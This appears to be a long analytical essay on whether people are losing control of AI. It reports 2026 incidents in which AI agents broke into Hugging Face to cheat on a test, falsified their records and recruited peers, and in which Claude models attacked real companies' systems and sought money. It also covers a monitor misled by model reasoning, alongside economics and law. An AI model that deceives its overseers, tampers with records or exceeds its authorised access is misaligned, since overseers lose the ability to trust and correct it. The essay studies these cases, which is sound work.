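The agents had worked out the answers within hours, but they still broke into another company to find out how OpenAI graded the test. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got an answer the wrong way. There was no such scorer, and they could have got perfect marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents also built something like an organisation. One agent with a large budget handed out work to hundreds of others, which passed parts of it on. Agents claimed ownership of projects, placed holds on shared equipment and vetoed each other's plans. After some impersonated others, agents began to sign their messages. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help everyone else cheat.

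Karnofsky's argument about strength in numbers assumed that many AI copies would cooperate against people, without explaining why they would. In July, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they were stuck on similar problems and were generally inclined to help their peers, and OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. At least one agent refused to take part, and a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked on LessWrong for its name so that people could honour it.

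More troubling, at least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. When agents explained why, they said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But staff use the same records to find out what an agent did, so a technique that fools the scorer could also prevent staff from noticing a fault.

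Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The inquiry did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site, so they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although other copies of that model had joined the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

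*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view from one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. The attack was the best evidence so far that agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone planning it. It was also noisy, and the victim was able to stop it.

### Claude's break-ins

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and found a fourth in August. In each, a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the exercises had left a connection open by mistake.

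The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software on a public site and then reached a security company's database. It needed an account to publish on the site, and it looked online for money to pay for something that would help it get one. Omohundro predicted that systems with almost any goal would seek money. Claude Mythos 5 did so, but only to cover a small expense while trying to finish an exercise.

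Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

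The company found no coordination between agents in these incidents, no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide anything. It was judging its own product, but METR has since agreed to investigate independently. The finding does not cover a British test in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that those agents did deceive people.

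In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the original incidents, one set that reads Claude's reasoning for signs of sabotage missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning persuaded the monitor, too, that nothing was real. An agent can therefore mislead its overseers unintentionally if it has first convinced itself of a convenient falsehood.

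### Reckless or after power?

Most of this evidence fits agents that pursue an assigned task recklessly. They misbehave mostly on hard or impossible tasks, and some of the misconduct stops when they learn that nobody has authorised it. Many agents in the July attack also gave up their own runs to help others cheat, which a system that valued its own survival above everything else would be unlikely to do.

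Users describe much the same behaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents. Overeagerness is the largest category, at 43%, and only 0.4% concern hidden backdoors, which would let someone or something back into a system later. Nobody has verified the complaints, an AI model sorted them, and people can only report what they notice. The low figure for backdoors is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely build them.

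There is less evidence for power-seeking, and it is odder. Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it, but this was in a game where the goal was to beat rivals. Some of the July agents faked entries in their own records, as a power-seeking system might do to avoid correction, but all the reasons investigators found concerned tricking the automatic scorer. The July agents also worked for a group, and some sacrificed their own tasks for it, so "pursuing an assigned task" does not quite describe them. Yet the group's only goal was to pass a test, and many of its volunteers believed they had already failed.

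Recklessness could also develop into something worse during training. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. An Anthropic study from August supports this. It found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Gray Swan's results.

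A patient, power-seeking system would hide, so the lack of a confirmed case doesn't prove that no such system exists. But METR found that agents in early 2026 were poor at stealth, so strongly power-seeking systems would probably have left more obvious traces than anyone has found. This evidence will weaken as agents get better at hiding. A more direct test would be to offer an agent extra access that is useless for its task, since a merely reckless agent would have no reason to take it.

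If the agents are reckless rather than power-seeking, they are easier to deal with. Developers can remove impossible tasks, state clearly what is out of bounds and close off access, all of which would have made the incidents of 2026 less likely. Chan and colleagues still treat the July attack as an example of how people could lose control, because more capable agents might form networks that keep running outside their owner's systems and are hard to contain.

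People can also lose effective control to an agent that isn't seeking it. If an agent disables a monitor, people can no longer see the mistakes it would have revealed, whether the agent did so to gain power or to meet a deadline. Money, allies and freedom from supervision are much more useful to an agent whose task is long and broad. An agent that has to fix one button has little use for them, but one that has to keep a company profitable for years, or make each AI model better than the last, can use them for as long as it runs. An agent that builds AI models may also pass its tendencies on to them.

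Suppose the purchasing manager's agent, which still has a limit of $5,000 an order, needs to buy a machine that costs $20,000. It orders the parts in four separate orders and has the supplier assemble them. The factory gets its machine sooner and nobody complains, so other agents that read the order history start to do the same. After a few months, the limit no longer stops any purchase that an agent can split up. Although no agent was trying to take control from the manager, she has lost the rule that sent large purchases to her for a decision. Her daily cap of $1 million still applies.

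## Would law, ownership and elections still bind an economy run by machines?

The purchasing manager could ask her company to enforce her rule again, and the company would probably agree because it still needs her. Courts, property rights and elections protect people on a larger scale. Hanson expects the law to keep protecting people in an economy run by machines, because the machines would need it too. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions would stop serving people once they no longer needed human work. In the concentration account, the people who command the machines could ignore those institutions. No one has seen such an economy, but some governments already get most of their money from oil and need their citizens' work and taxes much less.

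### Governments that live on oil

A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and still pay for police and favours to supporters. If institutions serve people only as long as the institutions need their work, we would expect people in such countries to have little say in how they are governed.

Ross's 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. A pooled analysis of 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy, and no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Taxes seem to be part of the explanation. In a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not.

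Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no sign of a resource curse. They thought earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for the effects of oil. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s but wrong about the years since about 1980. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year.

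Foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments took a larger share by nationalising their oil industries or forcing better contracts on the companies. If this explanation is right, a profitable AI industry would free a government from depending on its people only if the government collected much of the profit. Most rich countries are far from that point. *The Intelligence Curse* puts corporate taxes at 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

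The evidence on democracies is more mixed. Some of the studies in Ross's review found that oil makes them more stable, some found no effect, and a few found that it strengthens rich democracies and undermines poor ones. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a curse when they did not account for each country's existing institutions.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine credit Norway's strong democracy in their essays, but a reader objected on the forum LessWrong that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that institutions made the difference.

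Guyana is a better test, because it was a fragile democracy when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. Oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue. After losing the 2020 election, the ruling party refused to hand over power for five months. Yet *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) blames the country's political troubles on winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and a party elite with little commitment to democracy. In 2014, before the oil was found, the president had suspended parliament to avoid a no-confidence vote. However, Guyana has produced oil only since 2019, so slower effects may not have appeared yet.

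Autocrats with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year. Oman expanded public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler depended much on his people's work, but Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt.

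Established democracies can take in a great deal of unearned money without abandoning their citizens, and some dictators spend it on the public to stay in power. The claim that institutions serve people only while they need people's labour is therefore too strong. Good evidence supports the more modest claim that rulers who don't need taxes are harder to remove.

AI could be worse than oil because it could remove protections that oil left in place. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, officials and doctors, and its ruler may have reason to fear a crowd. Machines could replace the soldiers and officials and put down the crowd. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare their people for other work. But AI may be less dangerous in another respect, because competing companies can offer similar systems and drive down the profits that a government would depend on. No oil state's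 experience shows how long Norway's institutions would last if the country needed hardly anyone's work, since about 70% of Norway's revenue still comes from sources other than oil.

### What happens to wages

An economy could come to resemble an oil state without anyone planning it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models how this might happen. It assumes that, with enough computing power, machines can do every kind of useful work, including physical and social work. It also assumes that computing power grows without limit, and that competitive markets pay workers and the owners of computers what each adds to output.

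Restrepo distinguishes work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy and food, from work that need not, such as live entertainment. Machines eventually do all work of the first kind, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some of the second kind to themselves, but only because their wages are too low to make replacing them with computers worthwhile.

Wages do not fall to zero, because a worker saves computing power that could do something else. Suppose that one unit of computing power can replace one worker and earns $50,000 a year. An employer will then pay a worker up to $50,000, but no more. In an economy with 100 such workers, total wages stay at $5 million however many computers it builds:

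| Units of computing power | Total income | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | $55 million | 9% |
| 10,000 | $505 million | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | $50 billion | 0.01% |

If the government taxed all income at the same rate, the last column would also show the share of its revenue that came from wages. By the third row, it would depend on its workers for revenue less than Saudi Arabia's government does, without anyone having disobeyed an order or broken a law.

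Restrepo argues that workers' total pay in this model would be at least as high as before machines could do their jobs. If it were lower, some of them could move to a zone without AI, work as they used to and produce more than they were being paid. This reasoning requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce things in the economy. If workers in the zone also need land or energy, they have to outbid the machines for it.

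Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a much worse result because workers in their model use machines and buildings from the start. At first automation raises wages, since better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. But once machines can do nearly everything, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. With their starting numbers, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a loss of almost two thirds. Going back to the old way of working would not help, because each worker produced about 2.1 units of output with 4.6 units of capital, and renting that much capital would now cost 2.3.

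The speed of automation matters in both models. If full automation takes 20 years, wages in Korinek and Suh's simulation rise slightly before they collapse. If it takes five, they collapse after about three years, while the economy is starting to grow by 18% a year. In another scenario, AI automates many jobs quickly but some tasks remain very hard. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make human work scarce again. A government that saw only the collapse might not expect the recovery, and workers would need other income during the years before it came.

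Restrepo expects a smooth transition if computing power is scarce and sudden losses for some workers if it is plentiful. A software-driven intelligence explosion could produce either, because AI systems would quickly discover how to automate jobs but would have to run on existing chips. In the model's background figures, all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The computers would therefore match 100,000 brains at most, which suggests that chips would be scarce. But AI systems may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, as Chan and colleagues assume when they estimate that one company could run millions of automated researchers.

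The law could affect the result in either model. Korinek and Suh show that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, even when machines could do them. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns, much as Norway does with oil. Both measures cost somebody money. Myerson points out that the usual economic defence of new technology, that the winners gain more than the losers lose, is less persuasive when it is unclear whether the winners will compensate the losers. In an economy like the one in the table's third row, the losers would have to win that compensation through politics, because a strike would stop only 1% of production.

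### Can an AI system own a company?

Under current US law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own property or make a contract in its own name. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws to keep it that way, mainly to stop judges from deciding otherwise. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026).

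A company, however, is a legal person and can own things that an AI system can't. AI Frontiers notes that the new state laws do not address whether agents may run a company. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human, but a director can take an agent's advice on every decision. Limited liability companies have looser rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set one up, write into its founding agreement that it will follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

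Legislators disagree about whether AI systems should be able to own property and run companies. The Missouri Senate's *SB 1474* would prevent AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers or directors, and a bill in the Ohio Legislature would also bar them from those posts. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal to give an AI agent its own legal entity, supervised by a regulator, that could sign contracts, own property and be sued. Another state plan, reported in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026), is for AI-run businesses that would need only one human.

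That human could have very little control. Suppose she is the registered owner of a company whose agents sign a thousand contracts a day. She receives the profits, customers know whom to sue, and she can close the company whenever she likes. But if she can't follow what the agents have agreed to, she doesn't know when she should close it or what she would owe if she did. A ban on machine ownership would not help her, because she is already the owner.

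Ownership also gives courts less leverage when companies are very cheap to create. The economist Claudio Zucca argues this in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Suppose an owner has $1 million and any deal her AI agents make could do $1 million of damage. If she keeps all the money in one company, a victim can recover the full loss. If she splits it evenly among a thousand companies, a victim can recover only $1,000 from the one responsible, unless a court makes the owner pay. A thousand companies would be a nuisance for human managers to run, but might not be for AI agents.

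Zucca adds that a single defect could cause harm at all the companies at once if they use the same AI model. Pooling their risks, as an insurer does, would then help little. Preventing the defect would be mostly up to the developer, who at present would pay for only a small part of the damage.

This is a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property so that they have something to lose. A fine deters an AI system only if the system can't first move its money to a new company. AI Frontiers suggests that courts could instead cut off a lawbreaking system's computing power, which is harder to hide than money. It also warns that a company could copy digital "persons" in huge numbers and dominate elections if they could vote. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose legal personhood for AI altogether. They recommend, among other things, keeping natural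 persons in control, requiring registration, and making decisions readable by people. Such rules would help the owner of the agent-run company more than a ban on machine ownership would, though she would still need time to read the decisions.

### When there is no time to decide

On 6 May 2010, trading programs made American share prices fall suddenly in what became known as the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US market regulators, describes how it happened. A fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and sold them on to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the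 high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more.

The Chicago exchange's computers then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Meanwhile, some people sold shares in well-known companies for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Every program had done what its owner told it to do, but the episode unfolded too quickly for the owners to understand it and step in.

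Regulators responded by requiring pauses for individual shares. If a price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in that share had to stop for another five. But on 24 August 2015, exchanges imposed almost 1,300 of these halts, which made it harder for traders to value funds that held the halted shares. The basic remedy was still sound. It gave people time to react by making the programs wait, and because the rule applied to everyone, nobody lost business by obeying it.

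No one can make both sides in a war wait, as an exchange can with traders. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams sharing the work equally would each have had less than half an hour per target, unless planners had checked the targets beforehand.

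One strike during the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to press reports cited in *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir disputes that its software was responsible and says there is no evidence that it was, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) in Outlook India.

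The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). A human may well have approved the strike, and if the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer working without a computer might have made the same mistake. The approval is evidence of effective control only if the person who gave it had the time and information to notice that the building was a school.

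### What governments can still make AI companies do

AI companies still have offices, bank accounts and executives that a government can reach. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If the state wins, other companies will have a stronger financial reason to restrict what their agents can access. But a court will decide the case long after the attack, and by then the companies will be using different models.

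The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It confirmed the subpoenas in October, and they reportedly seek documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (2026) that the commission was relying on its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

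The commission can go to court if a company withholds evidence, whereas METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. But the commission's staff must still know what to ask for and be able to understand the answers.

A dispute in December tested mainly how far the law reaches. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their AI systems had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and to limit later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement that did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access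 to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The agency had made a request, not given an order, and the companies had not ignored the government. But the agency knew about the weaknesses because the companies had told it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), but she also gave a reason not to slow the research at all. She pointed out that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

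### Why a company won't pause alone

Anthropic makes a similar argument about AI development as a whole. It thinks more time to prepare would probably be good for the world, but that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic therefore expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had.

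These conditions would be hard to meet. Well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same terms and agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it, and who would settle disputes. Anthropic points out that a company can hide the training of a model much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and that the chips have many other uses. A company that secretly continued might take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for nuclear missiles, but the systems and the trust behind them took decades to build.

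One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company was ahead. A firm with a four-month lead that stopped for four months would lose its lead. It would have the same problem as the firm that paid for human approvals while its rival did not.

The argument is convenient for a company that makes money by continuing. A pause by one company might also do more than change the ranking, since it could show that stopping was possible and put pressure on governments to require it of others. Still, the trading halts worked because they met these conditions. A stock exchange can see every trade and stop all the traders at once. A government could do something similar to the AI companies in its own country if it could inspect their computers, but nobody yet has that power across countries.

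### How far AI has spread

Most of the economy still needs people. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is rising gradually and is already above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of the companies surveyed reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

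These numbers fit Narayanan's view that organisations change slowly, and they are far from the economy in Restrepo's model. If they are a fair guide, workers can still strike, governments still need workers' taxes, and people have time to strengthen the institutions that protect them. The surveys probably overstate how much work machines have taken over, because a business can count as a user if a few of its staff draft emails with a chatbot.

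The next stage could be faster. A factory owner who wanted electric power had to buy new motors, but a business that already uses AI can get a much more capable system through a software update. The business would still have to decide how much to delegate, while its rivals faced the same decision. The surveys also provide little information about what happens inside AI companies.

Anthropic observes that more intelligence can't bring an election forward from the date a constitution sets. If AI research ran ten times as fast as today, the two years between elections to the US Congress would contain twenty years of progress at the present pace. Voters could still remove their representatives, but by then the laws those representatives had promised to pass might concern machines nobody used any more.

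## What signs would show that control is passing

To act in time, voters and regulators would need warning that control was passing to machines. Most published figures describe how fast AI is improving, which is easier to measure than how well people control it. But the rate of improvement doesn't by itself show whether people are losing control, because they can still control a system that is improving rapidly and may be unable to do without one that has not improved for years.

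### Acceleration, lapse and loss

Three events are easy to confuse: AI progress accelerates, people let their control lapse (for instance, by approving work they no longer read), or people lose control and cannot regain it without unacceptable sacrifices.

Faster research, a lapse of control and a loss of control can each happen without the others. Anthropic's research sped up in 2026 while its staff still chose the problems. A purchasing manager who signs ten orders a day without reading them has let her control lapse, but she can start reading them again tomorrow. A hospital where nobody remembers how to schedule operations by hand may have lost control of its scheduling software, even if the software has not changed since it was installed.

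A lapse in oversight may also be harmless. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers who use modern languages can write far more complex software than they could in machine code, and it still does roughly what they intended. They rarely check the machine code because compilers, the programs that produce it, rarely make mistakes.

Faster AI research is poor evidence that humans are losing control, because several accounts with different outcomes include it. It could lead to an AI takeover or help a few people command everyone else, but humans could also keep control if oversight improves quickly enough. Acceleration does make losing control more likely, because a company gives up more progress by pausing when research is moving faster. Finding out whether people could still regain control requires examining the controls themselves.

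The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as when a system has left its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. It proposes watching for this with indications and warning, a method from intelligence work. Analysts decide in advance what an enemy would have to do before attacking, such as moving fuel to the border, and then look for those actions. Deciding in advance makes it harder for them to explain away the evidence later. But the definition would not cover the displacement account, in which every system may stay within its limits.

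### What AI companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that use AI in their own research. The metrics are meant to track how much oversight the research needs, how much it gets, and whether the gap is growing. AI could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them more closely than human staff would tolerate. It could also widen the gap by producing more work to check and making each decision more consequential.

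Five of the measures come from experiments. They include tests of research skill, tests for misaligned behaviour, and estimates of how much less computing power is needed each year to reach the same performance. Another compares AI systems working alone with people working alone and with mixed teams. This comparison can show whether a person who mainly supervises a system still improves its results. If the system does just as well alone, the supervisor's role may be only nominal.

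The experiment most directly relevant to control is to tell an AI system to sabotage research and count how often the company's monitors catch it. A METR researcher did something similar at Anthropic by playing the role of a disloyal model. Such an experiment shows whether the monitors work, but not whether a system would attempt sabotage without being told to.

Staff surveys could also measure how much AI speeds up people's work and what part it plays in major decisions, such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. For each decision, staff would report whether AI drew up the options and whether people adopted its recommendation with little change. Someone who always adopts the recommendation is no longer making the decisions, but may not want to admit that in a survey.

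Surveys can also mislead when nobody is hiding anything. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, it criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

Measures of daily work are probably the most informative. Software could record how researchers divide their time between doing research and directing or checking AI. Suppose a team spends 10 hours a week reviewing 100 changes to its code, or six minutes for each. A year later, it spends 20 hours on 1,200 changes, or one minute for each. The time spent on oversight has doubled, but each change gets a sixth of the attention. Hours of review are therefore informative only when compared with the amount of work being reviewed.

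A company could also randomly sample AI-written code and analysis and record which faults people found, how serious they were, and whether they turned up before or after the work went into use. If reviewers miss serious faults more often while the amount of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than it gets.

A method that ecologists use to count animals can help estimate how many faults escape every reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each find 20 faults, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so she probably found about half of all the faults. That suggests a total of 40, of which the two together found 30 and missed about 10. This works only if the reviewers make independent mistakes. If they are two versions of the same AI model, they might find 18 of the same faults, and the same calculation would give a total of about 22. The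 company would then think it had found nearly all the faults, even if there were really 40.

The last daily measure is the number of times AI systems subvert oversight in real work, for example by hiding misbehaviour or tampering with a test. A raw count is hard to interpret because better monitors find more incidents. Suppose monitors catch 10% of 100 attempts in one year and 60% of 50 attempts the next. Reported incidents rise from 10 to 30 although attempts have halved. If the sabotage experiment gives a good estimate of the share that monitors catch, the company can correct for this. The correction would still miss any kind of subversion that the experiment did not include.

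The remaining four measures concern the organisation: how many researchers it employs, how it uses its computing power, what share of its research spending goes on computing, and what AI systems are allowed to do without approval. Computing's share of spending should rise as machines replace people. But a company that spends $60 million on staff and $40 million on computing could raise that share from 40% to 80% without replacing anyone, by buying another $200 million of computing for a larger training run. Telling these two causes apart also requires knowing how much of the computing runs agents that do research.

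The number of researchers may also be a misleading sign of control, because people can become more valuable while machines still depend on them for a few tasks. The list of permissions shows only formal control, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company may grant exceptions easily and that people may give approval with little scrutiny.

Small changes in the share of work that is automated can matter a great deal. If people do the rest at their old pace, automating 90% of a project can make it at most ten times as fast. Automating 99% raises that limit to a hundred times.

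Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

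The AI Security Institute (AISI) is concerned that development could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Its November primer considers what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. AISI's earlier *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that recent progress had already outpaced several of the practices used to oversee the most advanced systems. One way to track this would be to compare how long an evaluation takes with how often new models arrive. METR's study of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and came out on 5 November. Anthropic's safety report on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated four days later.

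### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Several companies have set thresholds for AI that helps to build AI. OpenAI's "High" level applies to models that would help each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could greatly accelerate AI development. These thresholds concern usefulness and speed, so a company could cross one while keeping full control of its systems, or lose control without crossing it.

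Anthropic's threshold has become the most contested. An earlier version described two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, happening in one year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold can be met in two ways under the current policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this.

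The other is a doubling of the baseline pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy also applies if Anthropic expects such a doubling.

Anthropic revised its description of the danger twice in about two weeks as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In a filing on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, and gave as its reasons how fast the company was progressing overall and what it expected from future models. It did not name those models or say how much acceleration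 it expected from them. Both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall progress.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra concluded that it had, based on METR's other report, which covers the period to October. These opinions concern different months, so they conflict less than they seem to.

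Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled also depends on the baseline. Cotra compares it with the company's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. According to Zinner, the policy also compares it with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. METR's central estimates imply that the pace had doubled from the old one, but that it would have risen to 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI had therefore made it only 1.67 times as fast. The pace would have to reach 2.4 times the old one to be double on both comparisons. METR's estimates are too uncertain to settle the question.

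Meeting the threshold affects what Anthropic does next, but it does not show that the company has lost control of anything. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Those records could provide much better evidence about control than the threshold does. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

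### Signs in the wider economy and in conversation

A company could keep good records of its own agents while people elsewhere were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measures for society as a whole. In the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. In politics, they would track how complex laws become and how much AI does in courts, policymaking and the security services. In culture, they would track how much popular material AI produces and how close people's relationships with it become.

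Some of these measures are ambiguous. Laws, for example, have grown more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Labour's share of income is easier to obtain, but it measures pay rather than influence. A manager who signs whatever her AI agent proposes may draw the same salary as one who decides for herself. Unsupervised spending is more relevant to the displacement account, because it shows where people have stopped making decisions.

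*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens when individuals ask AI for advice. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases that could lead someone to believe false things, adopt judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Some users appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them.

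The study measured the potential for such harm and usually could not establish what happened afterwards. Even a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 cases in 100 million conversations. The researchers also found that the potential for harm had increased over time, and that users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for harm. People who are handing over their judgement may therefore be pleased with the service, so complaints and satisfaction surveys would give little warning.

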